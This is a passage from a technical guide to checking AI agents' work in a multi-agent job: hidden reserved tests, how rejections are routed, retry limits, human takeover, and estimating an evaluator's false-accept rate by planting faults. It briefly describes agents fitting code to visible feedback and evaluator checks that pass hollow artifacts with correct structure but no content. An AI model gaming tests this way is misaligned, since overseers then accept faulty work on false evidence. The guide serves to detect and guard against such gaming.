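The evaluator can also reserve some tests and keep them out of the feedback. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes a similar practice in *EdgeBench*, which shows agents the scores of the work they submit but also scores their workspaces at fixed intervals and never shows them those results. In the export job, a candidate would have to pass the reserved tests before acceptance. If it failed these but passed everything else, the worker may have fitted the code to the feedback, and the operator should replace the reserved tests before another attempt.

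### The path after a rejection

The path starts with a check that the rejection is real:

1. The evaluator confirms that its tests ran and that the stored outputs support the verdict. If the evaluator couldn't judge the candidate, the operator repairs the set-up and the attempt doesn't count.
2. The operator receives the full verdict, including the hidden inputs and expected results.
3. The orchestrator receives the failed criteria, a general description of each failure and the tickets that cover them.
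4. The orchestrator proposes what to reopen, and the evaluator checks the proposal against the evidence.
5. Each affected worker receives only the failures that concern its ticket. The evaluator doesn't suggest a repair.

| What the evidence shows | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| One artifact fails its own criteria | That ticket |
| The parts pass alone but fail together | The plan, to settle how they connect |
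| Every ticket succeeded but part of the request is missing | The plan, to add the missing work |
| The known good solution also fails | The test |
| The criterion has two reasonable readings | The criteria, after the operator asks the customer |

Before blaming the worker, the orchestrator should also check the log to see whether the worker did anything. *Bounded Loops* describes a job that used up all its attempts without the agent ever running, because a missing setting made it exit at once. In another case, an agent was rejected four times on every task because its software had denied it permission to write files. Retrying could not have fixed either problem.

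The operator needs one repair limit for the whole job as well as a limit for each ticket. If every ticket had its own repair allowance, repairs to the permission check and the endpoint could keep reopening each other's tickets, with each repair undoing the last. In *Bounded Loops*, the maximum number of attempts is the sum of the ticket limits multiplied by one more than the number of repair rounds. If the export's three tickets allow three attempts each and the job allows two repair rounds, the maximum is 9 × 3 = 27. The evaluator would check at most three complete candidates. At a 2% false-accept rate, the chance of wrongly accepting a hopeless one is about 6%.

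A person should take over when the job reaches its limit, or earlier if two attempts in a row leave the results unchanged. A person should also decide what to do if somebody disputes a verdict, there are signs of cheating in the records, or the remedy would change the criteria. They can stop the job, reduce its scope with the customer's agreement, assign a different worker, or allow one more attempt, which is usually the worst choice if nothing has changed.

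### Measuring the evaluator

All the retry calculations depend on a false-accept rate that few operators know. They can estimate it by giving the evaluator work whose correct verdict they already know:

1. Someone who hasn't seen the hidden tests plants one fault in each of many copies of the known good solution.
2. The same person makes other copies with harmless differences, such as new variable names or another correct method.
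3. The operator records the right verdict for each copy before the evaluator sees any of them.
4. The evaluator judges the copies in random order under its normal procedure, without knowing which are faulty.
5. The operator counts false accepts among the faulty copies, false rejects among the good ones, and cases with no verdict separately.

The last count matters because missing verdicts can hide a bad evaluator. In an early measurement for *Bounded Loops*, 84 of 233 test cases had no verdict and were left out of the calculation. The false-accept rate for the remaining cases looked perfect because the hard cases had been excluded.

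The faults also have to be new to the evaluator. After its developers repaired their checks, the checks accepted none of 209 faulty artifacts, but the developers had used the same kinds of fault to find the problems they repaired. They then froze the checks and tried a new kind of fault, which kept each artifact's structure but removed its content. The checks accepted 14 of 60 such artifacts (23.3%). For the export, the equivalent would be a file with all the right column headings and no records.

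A person should review every apparent false accept before counting it. In that second test, seven of the original 21 turned out to be mislabeled. For instance, one rule banned fixed delays in tests, and removing the tests' content also removed the delays, so the check was right to pass the result.

An evaluator that catches all 50 planted faults could still have a false-accept rate as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 2% would require catching about 150 out of 150. Few operators will plant 150 faults for one feature, but they can combine results from similar jobs as long as the evaluator's model, instructions and tools stay the same. Until they have enough results, it is safer to base the retry limit on the upper end of the estimate. At 6%, the limit would be one attempt to keep the risk of accepting faulty work within 10%.
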